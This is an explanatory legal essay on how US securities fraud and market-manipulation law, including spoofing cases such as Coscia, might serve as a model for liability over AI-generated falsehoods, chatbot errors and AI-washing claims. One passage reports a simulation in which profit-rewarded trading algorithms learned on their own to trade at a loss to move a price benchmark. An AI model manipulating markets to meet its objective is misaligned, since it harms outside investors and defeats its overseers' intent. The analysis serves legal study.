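# Securities Fraud and Market Manipulation Law as a Model for Liability over AI-Generated Deception

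## What securities law forbids, and who stands behind an AI-generated falsehood

Securities fraud law makes it unlawful to deceive people who buy and sell stocks, bonds and other investments. The related law of market manipulation forbids conduct that gives investors a false signal about a security's price, supply or demand. In the United States, both rest mainly on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress passed after the crash of 1929. Courts have since worked out when a falsehood that affects investments is unlawful, what the speaker must have known, and who can recover a loss. Lawyers and legislators now look to those rules as a possible model for liability for AI-generated falsehoods, meaning false or misleading statements, images or signals that an AI system produces, whether or not a person asked for them.

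### The statutes

*Market Manipulation Under US Federal Law* (Rahman, 2021) explains that the Securities Act of 1933 deals mostly with how companies register and sell new securities, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 with the trading that follows. The 1934 Act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which brings civil cases. The Department of Justice prosecutes willful violations, and an individual convicted of criminal manipulation under the Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

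Section 9(a) of the 1934 Act forbids wash sales and matched orders when their purpose is to create a false appearance of active trading. A wash sale is a trade in which the security never really changes owner. In a matched order, a trader enters an order to buy knowing that someone has entered, or will enter, an order to sell of about the same size, at about the same time and price. The section also forbids a series of trades that moves a price in order to draw other people into buying or selling.

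Section 9(a)(4) prohibits brokers, dealers and anyone else buying or selling a security from making a materially false statement to induce a trade if they knew, or "had reasonable ground to believe", that it was false. Rahman paraphrases this as a ban on knowingly spreading false information, which is narrower than the text. The difference could matter a good deal for AI, because a company can have good grounds to believe that its software gives wrong answers without anyone there knowing of a particular wrong answer. But under Section 9(f), private plaintiffs can sue only a person who "willfully participates" in the violation, and only if the plaintiffs bought or sold at a price that the violation affected.

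Section 10(b) is much looser. As the U.S. Code has it, nobody may use "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with buying or selling a security, in breach of whatever rules the SEC makes. Everything therefore depends on the rules, and the important one is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, prints it under the title *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*. It has three clauses:

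- (a) bans any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud";
- (b) bans untrue statements of material fact, and half-truths, which omit a material fact that the speaker needed to include to keep the rest from misleading;
- (c) bans any act or course of business that operates as a fraud on any person.

Silence alone does not breach clause (b). In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company's failure to disclose something cannot support a private suit under that clause unless the omission makes a statement misleading. But the rule as a whole also covers conduct. Rahman describes Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 as catch-all measures that Congress and the SEC left vague on purpose to reach schemes nobody had thought of yet. Rahman also notes that the Supreme Court has treated conduct by itself as capable of deceiving. A forged video of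 a chief executive or a burst of sham orders can violate the rule, just as a false press release can.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Neither Section 10(b) nor Rule 10b-5 mentions lawsuits by investors. Courts inferred the right to sue and then built up its elements case by case. The Supreme Court listed six of them in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), and Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects 'Price Inflation' Theory of Pleading and Proving Loss Causation* reproduces the list. In plain words, the investor must prove:

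1. a material falsehood or omission, where "material" means that a reasonable investor would think the fact important;
2. scienter, the guilty state of mind, which means an intent to deceive or, in most US courts, recklessness;
3. a connection with the purchase or sale of a security;
4. reliance, the link between the falsehood and the investor's decision;
5. economic loss;
6. loss causation, meaning that the falsehood, and not something else, caused the loss.

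Recklessness here is a good deal worse than carelessness. Rahman gives the courts' usual formula, an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care.

These elements look like those of ordinary fraud, and Open Casebook, an online collection of teaching materials for law students, treats the two sets as apparently the same. The large difference is in how investors prove reliance. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court approved a presumption that investors had relied on a company's public statements, so that each investor did not have to prove reliance separately. The Court relied partly on the fraud-on-the-market theory, which holds that buyers in an efficient market rely on the price, and that the price reflects public falsehoods. Without the presumption, which the defendant may rebut, thousands of small investors could hardly sue together, because each would have to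 show what he or she had read and believed.

*Dura* was about loss causation. Investors in a drug company argued that paying an inflated price was itself a loss. Justice Breyer, in the unanimous opinion excerpted in JURIST's *Securities fraud claims ruling* (2005), rejected that argument and required proof that the fraud caused an economic loss. An investor who overpays but resells before the truth comes out may have lost nothing.

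A private suit is one of several ways to bring a deceiver to court. The SEC can also enforce Rule 10b-5, and it does not need to show that any investor relied on the falsehood. *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) held that the agency must still prove scienter under that rule, but need only prove negligence under two of the three anti-fraud clauses in Section 17(a) of the 1933 Act, which covers the offer and sale of securities. State common-law claims for fraud and negligent misrepresentation also remain available. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue under its consumer-protection law, the FTC Act, which does not allow deceived consumers to sue.

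| Claim | State of mind the claimant must prove | Must the claimant prove reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Private suit under Rule 10b-5 | Scienter: intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness | Yes, but courts presume it for public falsehoods in an efficient market |
| SEC action | Scienter under Rule 10b-5; negligence under parts of the 1933 Act | No |
| FTC deception case | None | No; a practice likely to mislead is enough |
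| Common-law deceit | Knowledge that the statement is false, or recklessness about its truth, with intent that the victim act on it | Yes, actual reliance |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Failure to take reasonable care | Yes, and the reliance must be justifiable |
| Defamation | Actual malice (knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard of the truth) if the victim is a public figure; usually at least negligence if not | No; the victim is the person the statement is about, not the person it deceives |

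In *Mirkin v. Wasserman* (1993), investors sought to use the *Basic* presumption of reliance in a state-law claim. The California Supreme Court called it settled that a plaintiff in deceit must plead actual reliance on the misrepresentation.

The FTC is at the other end of the table. In a policy statement to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out a three-part test. There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead; the agency judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances; and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about a product. No one has to have actually been deceived. If a seller aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would take it. The agency presumes that express claims are material, and it warns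 that fine print may not correct a misleading headline. A seller's knowledge can help establish materiality, but it is not an element of the offence, so a company that honestly believed its false claim can still lose.

### User, deployer and developer

Most AI-generated falsehoods involve up to three parties. The developer trains the model and supplies it to others, the deployer uses it in a product, service or trading system, and the user gives it instructions or questions. One company may be both developer and deployer, and a user may commit fraud or be its victim. Whom the law can hold liable depends heavily on how the falsehood came about, and people often lump four quite different situations together as "AI deception."

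The easiest case for existing law is a person who uses AI to lie. A user who generates a fake photograph or recording to move a stock has the intent that Rule 10b-5 requires, and the software is an instrument, as a telephone would be. Rauterberg (2025) remarks in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that an executive who commits securities fraud on Twitter poses no particularly difficult legal problem, and using an image generator to commit fraud seems no different in kind. The user may be hard to find, especially when the fake is anonymous, like the image of an explosion at the Pentagon that circulated in May 2023, but that is a problem of detection rather than liability.

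Liability is harder to assign when a deployer's system produces a false statement that nobody asked for. A customer asks a company's chatbot an honest question and gets a confident but wrong answer, known as a hallucination. No one at the company chose the words or knew of them. The FTC's test seems well suited to this case because it has no state-of-mind element, but the agency has lately shown more interest in purpose. Its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on which public comment closed on July 31, targets companies that secretly steer a model's outputs toward ideological or other undisclosed ends. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, inaccuracies caused by technological limitations generally do not raise the same concerns.

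That falls short of immunity. The FTC reasons that companies market AI as a tool that gives useful and accurate answers, and that consumers reasonably expect it to try. On this theory, the deceptive statement is the company's promise about the system, and a wrong answer is mainly evidence that the promise was false. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* adds that, in the agency's view, misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough. A deployer whose bot gives a wrong answer to one customer in 25 could still face a deception claim.

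An AI agent may also mislead people because doing so serves a goal it was given. Rauterberg, a law professor at Michigan, tested this with colleagues in a simulated stock market. Their trading algorithms could buy and sell shares, and also held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the volume-weighted average price of trades in that market. The researchers rewarded the algorithms only for profit. Under two separate training methods, the algorithms learned to trade heavily at a loss, which moved the benchmark and earned more on the contract than the trading cost. A human who did this on purpose would plausibly have committed unlawful manipulation. The losers were outsiders with money tied to the benchmark. The other traders in the market came out ahead on average, so they had no reason to report anything. The simulation cannot show how common such trading is on real exchanges, but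 it shows that algorithms can learn to trade this way without anyone instructing them to.

Finally, a company may make false or exaggerated claims about its own use of AI, which securities lawyers call AI washing. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes a similar consumer case. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate when independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, not much better than guessing if half the texts are machine-written. People made the claim and AI was only its subject, so the existing rules apply without difficulty. Inside Privacy notes that the FTC's earlier AI initiatives largely concerned claims of this sort. Success in such cases is therefore weak evidence that the same law can handle a chatbot's hallucinations.

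### Why writers turn to this law, and the main doubt

Much of the interest comes from what AI may do to financial markets themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct* (2026), a summary of a longer law review article, Temple University law professor Tom C.W. Lin argues that people have always tried to manipulate markets, and that AI lets them do it more cheaply and on a larger scale. Some methods rely on speed. In pinging, a program submits and cancels many orders to expose other programs' planned trades. In spoofing, a trader places orders he or she means to cancel, to create a false impression of demand. Lin is more worried about "financial deepfakes", which are convincing false images, documents, videos and recordings of companies and executives. These could move a single stock or a whole market, and might in time make investors unwilling to trust genuine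 information.

Lin then names two risks that AI adds to the financial system, beyond the "too big to fail" problem of the 2008 crisis. One is "too fast to stop", because a falsehood may do its damage before anyone can correct it. The other is "too opaque to understand", because the people who set a machine's objective may not be able to tell how it pursues that objective, or whether it does so lawfully. Lin proposes fairly conventional remedies: stronger penalties and incentives for financial intermediaries to manage AI risks, long-term passive investing for ordinary people, and disclosure rules, examinations and stress tests that take account of AI.

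This argument is about markets. Treating securities law as a model for AI deception in general is a further step, though there is a reasonable case for it. Few areas of law have dealt so often with falsehoods that reach thousands of strangers at once and cost each of them a modest sum. Rule 10b-5 covers images and conduct as well as words, and a public agency can act when no victim has enough at stake to sue.

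The main doubt is that securities law was built around human intent and markets with prices, and many AI-generated falsehoods involve neither. Rauterberg writes that manipulation law requires deliberate misconduct, which may be difficult to prove "both in theory and practice" when an algorithm developed the strategy on its own. Lin's point about opacity strengthens this objection, because if a machine's overseers cannot tell how it pursues its objective, a prosecutor will struggle to show that they intended the deception. Rauterberg concludes that regulators should rely less on punishing individuals after the event and more on rules that shape the conduct of whole markets in advance.

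The *Basic* presumption of reliance works because a public lie affects the price that everyone pays. A chatbot's answer goes to one person in private and usually doesn't affect any price. Without a market, each customer would have to prove actual reliance, as in *Mirkin*.

### An invented example

The following case and its figures are invented. A fund company runs a customer-service chatbot on a model it licenses from a developer. Over some months, 50,000 customers ask the chatbot whether one of the company's bond funds has federal deposit insurance. The fund does not, because that insurance only protects bank deposits when a bank fails. The chatbot answers 48,000 customers correctly but tells the other 2,000 (4%) that the fund is insured. Of these, 500 buy shares in the fund and lose $2,000 each, for a total of $1,000,000.

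Other facts also bear on blame. The company logs its first complaint about the wrong answer after 200 of the purchases but leaves the chatbot running, and 300 more purchases follow. The developer's documents had warned from the start of errors on questions of this kind.

The company is the deployer here, and the users are the victims. Several elements of a Rule 10b-5 claim are easy to show. The statement was false, a cautious saver would obviously care about it, it concerned the purchase of a security, and the buyers lost money. The statement is also presumptively material under the FTC's test, because a flat "yes" is an express claim. But if this is an ordinary mutual fund, the buyers cannot sue under Section 9(f), even though the company was selling the fund and arguably had reasonable ground to believe that some answers were false. Section 9(f) requires an effect on the security's price,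 and the chatbot's answers did not affect the fund's share price, which follows from the value of the bonds it holds.

The dates matter for scienter. The 200 purchases before the complaint account for $400,000 of the loss, and the 300 after it for $600,000. A court that looked only at the complaint might find the company reckless only for the later purchases. The developer's warning could extend that finding to the full $1 million if the company had read it or had no excuse for not reading it. The warning also shows that the developer knew of the weakness and licensed the model anyway.

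## Telling a false statement of fact from sales talk

The fund company's chatbot told 2,000 customers that a bond fund had federal deposit insurance, which is a clearly false statement of fact. Most disputes are less clear. Companies praise their products, predict growth and promise to put safety first, and a judge has to decide which of those statements a reasonable person would take as fact. Judges often do this on a motion to dismiss, so a suit over vague wording can end before the plaintiff sees any internal documents.

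### The legal tests

A court first asks whether anyone could check the claim. Puffery is vague praise or optimism that no reasonable person would take as a statement of fact. In a 2009 suit against JPMorgan Chase, the federal appeals court in New York held that the bank's statements about its integrity and disciplined risk management were puffery because they were too general for investors to rely on. A number, a date or a description of how a product works is different because someone can compare it with the facts. Courts have mostly kept the doctrine despite the obvious objection that companies would hardly pay for vague praise if it persuaded nobody.

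A checkable claim must also be material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a missing fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would, not merely might, have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. *Basic v. Levinson*, the source of the presumption of reliance, applied this test to Rule 10b-5. Basic had denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. It argued that such talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that argument and told lower courts to weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude. The Court gave no formula, but roughly speaking, a 10% chance of an event that would double the share price matters more than a near-certain event that would move it by 1%.

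Putting "we believe" in front of a claim helps a company less than one might expect. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, said it believed that its contracts with drug makers were lawful, and the government later sued over some of them. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court described three ways in which an opinion can be unlawful:

- The speaker does not actually hold it.
- It contains a false fact. "We believe our model is the most accurate because outside auditors tested it" is false if no auditor did.
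- It leaves out facts about its basis, so that a reasonable investor would be misled about how the speaker reached it. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" might fairly assume that the company had asked a lawyer.

*Omnicare* concerned Section 11 of the 1933 Act, which covers statements in the documents that companies file to sell new securities. Appeals courts have since applied the decision's reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

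In *Macquarie* (2024), the Court held that silence alone does not breach clause (b) of Rule 10b-5. The decision rests on the difference between a half-truth and a pure omission. The Court gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. If he tells his parents nothing, that is a pure omission, but if he says he had dessert, that is a half-truth. In practice, much depends on how the plaintiff frames the silence, because companies make so many statements that a lawyer can usually find one that the missing fact would have qualified.

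Finally, a company that puts meaningful warnings beside a forecast can usually defeat a private suit if the forecast fails. Judges developed a doctrine that provides this protection, and Congress added a statutory safe harbor in 1995. Neither protects a false statement about the present. Boilerplate doesn't count as a meaningful warning, and a warning can itself mislead if it says a problem might occur when it already has. The statutory safe harbor also excludes statements by investment companies, such as mutual funds.

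### AI washing in SEC and criminal cases

These tests often matter for companies' claims about their own AI. In March 2024, the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said that it "put[s] collective data to work to make our artificial intelligence smarter", as quoted in FinanceFeeds' *SEC sues Delphia and Global Predictions out of $400,000 for “AI washing”*. "Smarter" alone would be puffery, but Delphia was also claiming to use its clients' data in its investment process, and the SEC found that it did not have that capability. Delphia made such statements from 2019 to 2023. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which is also a checkable claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

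Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a speech-recognition system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Cooley PubCo's *SEC charges AI washing* (2025) recounts that Presto told investors the product "eliminat[es] human order taking". At the time, the first version built on Presto's own technology needed a person to step in on every order. According to the SEC's order, workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of orders. For a time, Presto also used another company's technology without telling investors.

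Another of Presto's statements was a half-truth, misleading even though it may have been literally true. The company reported how often the system completed orders "without restaurant staff intervention", but the people who stepped in were workers in another country, not restaurant staff. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) explains that the SEC found the figure gave a false impression that the technology worked with little or no human input.

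NYU Law's record of the Presto case lists Section 17(a)(2) of the 1933 Act among the provisions charged. This is one of the two clauses under which the SEC need only prove negligence. *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025) describes the settlement as non-monetary.

The Nate case looks similar on its facts but had much more serious consequences. Nate was a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. In April 2025, the SEC sued its founder, Albert Saniger, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that the app worked without human intervention, when its automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines were placing the orders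 by hand. Presto and Nate made nearly the same claim, and the law of false statements treats the two alike. The difference between Presto's settlement without a penalty and Saniger's criminal charges depended mostly on what the authorities thought they could prove about the speaker's state of mind.

### Class actions and rulings

Private suits are more numerous. In *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, Shah, Riper and Nasta of the advisory firm Secretariat counted 51 securities class actions with AI-related allegations filed from 2020 through 2025. They included only suits under Rule 10b-5 or Section 11. They started with a Stanford database, which listed 53 AI-related cases through the first half of 2025, and removed those whose complaints made no specific allegation about AI, including one against SoundHound AI. They then searched the complaints filed in the second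 half of the year for more cases.

| Allegation | Suits | Share of the 51 |
|---|---|---|
| AI washing | 33 | 65% |
| Failure to disclose AI risks or limits | 18 | 35% |
| Failure of an AI algorithm | 6 | 12% |

The rows add up to more than 51 because some suits fall under more than one heading. Sixteen of the suits were filed in 2025, a record and about 8% of that year's federal securities class actions. Other counts differ slightly; Pao, Waxman and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, report seven AI-related filings in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. The label "AI-related" is partly a matter of judgment, so the growth is more reliable than any single total.

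Shah and colleagues cite a Law360 analysis of nine rulings between 2023 and mid-2025. In every one, the court dismissed at least part of the case. That count includes cases in which the main claim survived, so it may overstate how badly investors fared. Eight suits had settled by the end of January 2026, for a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally. That median comes from a small number of settlements that varied widely, including one of $189 million.

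The ruling over General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, shows where a court may draw the line between fact and sales talk. Investors objected to statements that Cruise's cars were "safer than human drivers" and truly "driverless". A federal court in Michigan dismissed some of the claims as puffery but, as Shah and colleagues report, let investors pursue the allegation that Cruise had misrepresented how much human oversight its cars needed. A company can count how often a person has to help a car. The surviving claim resembles those against Presto and Nate, and hidden human labor seems to be the kind of AI washing that courts and regulators recognize most easily.

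A California decision about Tesla went further. In December 2025, the state's motor vehicle regulator adopted an administrative judge's findings that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers, although Tesla told owners that the cars needed an attentive driver. The final decision came from an agency and applied consumer law rather than securities law, but it suggests that a product's name can be a statement of fact and that a warning elsewhere may not correct a misleading name.

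Risk warnings can themselves mislead investors. In a 2025 suit against The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, investors alleged that the company kept describing the risks of its AI platform in general terms after customers had already run into delays and difficulties in moving to the platform.

In October 2026, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency was watching for at least two types of AI-related fraud: the use of AI to dupe people on social media, and companies' failure to disclose their use of AI properly (Law360, *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*). *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) quotes him on the second: "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information". He also said that AI had made scams much easier and cheaper to produce at scale,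 and that brokers need processes to protect ordinary investors from them.

The number of cases that will follow is uncertain. The SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), though the agency's leaders say they do not measure success by case counts. A chatbot that misinforms a customer fits neither of Woodcock's categories very well, unless the company has also misled investors about the chatbot.

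### Is "safe" puffery?

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe when they were in fact harmful. They also allege that it falsely called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Texas followed later in October, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). California followed in November, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

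Nebraska accuses OpenAI of leading the public to believe that ChatGPT is "a safe tool that puts safety first", in the wording of KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). If OpenAI had said that to investors, a court might well call it puffery, because "safe" has no unit of measurement and everyone knows that no product is perfectly safe. But the company's actual words matter more than a prosecutor's paraphrase, and some of them are much more specific than others.

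The vaguest statements are in the Florida Attorney General's Office's (2026) complaint, which quotes OpenAI as describing safety as "core to our mission". That phrase states an aspiration and is hard to prove false. Chief executive Sam Altman's description of the GPT-5 model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is probably too colorful to take literally, although some buyers may have taken it as a claim about accuracy.

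In its advertising to parents, by contrast, OpenAI made a claim that is either true or false. It said that "always-on teen safety protections and additional parental controls are built into ChatGPT", as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* quotes it. The states say that users can easily get around some of the guardrails. OpenAI could answer that a protection may be on and still fail, just as a car's built-in airbag does not save every driver. The dispute would then be about how parents understand the words, and "always-on" seems chosen to suggest more than a feature that works some of the time.

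Other parts of the states' case require different tests. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states count OpenAI's age rating for its app (12+ and 13+) as part of a façade of safety. A rating looks like an opinion, but under *Omnicare*'s reasoning it implies that someone had a basis for choosing that age. The states also point to an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. To treat that pledge as a false statement under ordinary fraud law, the states would have to show that OpenAI never meant to keep it.

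Florida also alleges that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. On its own, that would be a pure omission. But the advertisements show ChatGPT, for example, helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and diagnosing problems with its crops, which plausibly makes the omission a half-truth.

In its reply to the eight suits, reproduced in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". The first phrase is mostly sales talk, and the second is cautionary language.

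Altman's public remarks could help either side. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general quoted him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The states see this remark as callous, but a defense lawyer might call it a warning that formed part of the total mix of information. That argument would carry some weight for professional investors, who follow such interviews, but it is much weaker for a parent who saw only the advertisement.

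Whether "safe" counts as a statement of fact may depend on which law applies. The states rely largely on their consumer-protection statutes, which generally resemble the FTC's deception test and judge a claim from the standpoint of the people it was aimed at. The FTC does not pursue obvious puffery, but parents deciding whether a child may use a product have good reason to take "safe" seriously. Even securities courts sometimes allow suits over statements about safety to proceed. In 2012, a federal court in West Virginia refused to dismiss a suit by investors in Massey Energy, a coal company that had promoted its commitment to safety before an explosion killed 29 miners. The word "safe" alone is therefore close to the line between puffery and fact, and OpenAI's descriptions of specific protections are statements of fact.

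### Applying the tests to chatbot output

The puffery doctrine protects vague sales talk, so it will rarely excuse a chatbot's error. Language models' errors tend to be specific, such as a wrong date, dosage, court citation or flat "yes", and are often stated in the same confident tone as correct answers.

The opinion rules are harder to apply to AI. The first route to liability in *Omnicare*, stating an opinion the speaker doesn't hold, makes little sense when it is unclear whether the speaker holds opinions. The other two still work because they depend on what a reasonable listener would understand. A customer who reads "I believe the fund is insured" on a fund company's website would probably assume that the system had consulted the fund's documents. If the system only produced a likely-sounding sentence without consulting them, the answer is misleading about its basis.

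The wording of the chatbot's answer in the fund example could have made a large difference:

| Chatbot's reply to "Is this fund federally insured?" | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "Yes, it is federally insured." | False statement of present fact |
| "I believe it is federally insured." | An opinion in form, but misleading if nothing supports it |
| "It holds only US government bonds." (Suppose this is true.) | Half-truth: it suggests a guarantee that does not protect the investor against a fall in the fund's price |
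| "It's our safest fund." | Depends on whether the company ranks its funds by risk |
| "It's a wonderful home for your savings." | Puffery, though a poor answer to the question |

"Federally insured" is easy to classify as a statement of fact. Congress considers the claim factual and dangerous enough that a separate federal banking law forbids anyone to represent an uninsured product as insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

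The claim "our safest fund" can be checked, although a lawyer would certainly argue that it is sales talk. The word "our" limits the comparison to a handful of products, and fund companies publish information about the risk of each. The claim is false if the company also runs a money-market fund with a much steadier price. If the bond fund is the company's least risky, the claim is true, but it may still mislead a customer who asked about insurance, because it does not answer the question. A chatbot's answer could become more or less specific when a customer rephrases the question, so a company cannot control how vague its claims are as carefully as it would in a brochure.

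The more likely defense is the general disclaimer, usually some version of "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." It has some force, because the warning often appears on the same screen as the answer and most people now know that chatbots get things wrong. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case, a Georgia court gave such warnings considerable weight.

Securities law would give such a disclaimer less weight. A statement that a fund is insured today is not a forecast, so the 1995 safe harbor would not apply even if mutual funds could use it. A disclaimer that appears under every answer also gives the customer no information about the particular answer, which is the usual complaint about boilerplate. If it were enough to avoid liability, a company could invite customers to ask about its products and take no responsibility for the replies.

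A specific correction would be a much better defense. American fund advertisements often carry the words "Not FDIC insured. May lose value." If that notice stood directly beside the chat window, the company could argue that a reasonable customer had the truth in front of them. The customer could reply that they had asked because they were unsure, and that the company's own system had answered yes. A court could side with either of them, and the size and position of the notice would matter.

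The general disclaimer also protects the company less after the first complaint. Until then, "AI can make mistakes" was at least an honest description of what the company knew, unless someone there had read the developer's warning about questions of this kind. Afterward, the company knew that its chatbot had given a wrong answer about this fund's insurance, but it still told customers only that mistakes were possible. The investors suing The Trade Desk make the same objection to its risk warnings. The disclaimer may do the company more harm than good in claims over the 300 purchases made after the complaint, on which customers lost $600,000.

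## Recognising manipulation that involves no false statement

The fund company's chatbot misled its customers in words, but traders can mislead a market without saying anything, because other people treat each order and each reported sale as evidence of what somebody thinks a security is worth. Manipulation law covers this kind of deception.

Section 10(b) does not define "manipulative" or "deceptive", and the Supreme Court has given the two words almost the same meaning. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), a parent company forced out the minority shareholders of a lumber business for $150 a share, though the shareholders said the shares were worth $772. The Court held that this was not manipulation, however unfair the price, because the company had disclosed what it was doing. In *Schreiber v. Burlington Northern* (1985), a company withdrew a takeover bid and replaced it with one that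 paid shareholders less. The Court applied the same reasoning to a related section on takeover bids and again found no manipulation, because the company had not misled anyone.

*Santa Fe* gave wash sales and matched orders as typical examples of manipulation, and neither needs a false statement. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, explain that traders assume reported prices come from people who really meant to buy and sell. If a trader sells shares to himself at $12, the report of a sale at $12 is accurate, but others wrongly infer from it that two people independently agreed on the price.

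### How a spoof order makes money

Spoofing misleads through orders rather than completed sales. An exchange's order book lists the open orders to buy and sell, and many traders use it to predict where the price will go. In the following invented example, a spoofer trades corn futures, each of which is a contract to buy or sell 5,000 bushels of corn at a later date.

| Step | Best buy orders | Best sell orders | What happens |
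|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 contracts at $3.04 | 20 contracts at $3.06 | The spoofer places a genuine order to buy 5 contracts at $3.03 |
| 2 | 20 contracts at $3.04 | 200 contracts at $3.05 | The spoofer places a spoof order to sell 200 contracts at $3.05 |
| 3 | 5 contracts at $3.03 | 200 contracts at $3.05 | Other traders expect a fall and cancel their buy orders at $3.04; one of them sells the spoofer 5 contracts at $3.03 |
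| 4 | 20 contracts at $3.04 | 20 contracts at $3.06 | The spoofer cancels the spoof order, and the price recovers |

The spoofer then does the same in reverse, with a genuine order to sell 5 contracts at $3.07 and a spoof order to buy 200. The spoofer gains 4 cents a bushel on 25,000 bushels, or $1,000. An honest trader who bought at $3.06 and immediately sold at $3.04 would have lost $500.

The spoofer risks someone accepting the spoof order, which would commit him to selling a million bushels of corn. He therefore needs software that cancels quickly, and its cancellation rules can later become evidence against him.

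### United States v. Coscia

Congress made spoofing in futures markets a crime in 2010, and Michael Coscia was the first person a jury convicted of it. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld his conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), which describes how he traded. Coscia had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, design two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. He began spoofing in August 2011 and continued for about ten weeks.

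In one round of copper trading, Coscia offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price and placed large buy orders at rising prices just below his offer. The price rose and he sold. He then bid for five contracts one price step lower, offered 184 for sale, and bought when the price fell. The round took about two-thirds of a second. One price step on five copper contracts is worth $62.50, but the programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times and earned him $1.4 million.

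The trial turned on whether Coscia meant to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Park testified that Coscia had wanted something "like a decoy" to "pump" the market, which Park took to mean getting a reaction from other traders' algorithms. Park also said the programs canceled the large orders in three situations: after a set time, usually some milliseconds; once the small order had traded in full; and as soon as anyone accepted part of a large order. The last rule is the hardest to explain innocently, because a trader who wants to sell 50 contracts has little reason to cancel the rest when a buyer takes ten.

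The trading records fitted Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. He left 0.57% of his large orders open for more than a second, compared with 65% for other high-frequency traders. When regulators had earlier asked him why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

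On appeal, Coscia argued that the spoofing law was too vague, since high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs. The Seventh Circuit answered that ordinary traders mean their orders to be filled if certain conditions arise, even if those conditions rarely do, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid being filled. It said that his programs' settings, taken together, "clearly indicate an intent to cancel". Prosecutors could convict him of spoofing without showing that he had moved the market.

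He also argued that his orders could not be fraudulent because anyone could have accepted them, and some traders did. The court replied that the orders were deceptive because they created the appearance of a moving market, even though each one was real. The same court went further in *United States v. Smith* (2025), which concerned three former JPMorgan traders. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, the judges reasoned that an order implies an intention to trade, and that a spoofer secretly intends not to trade. That reasoning brings a spoof order close to a false statement, which fits *Santa Fe* well. Quinn Emanuel, a firm that defends such cases, objects that it is odd to call an order false when the traders would have had to honor it if someone accepted.

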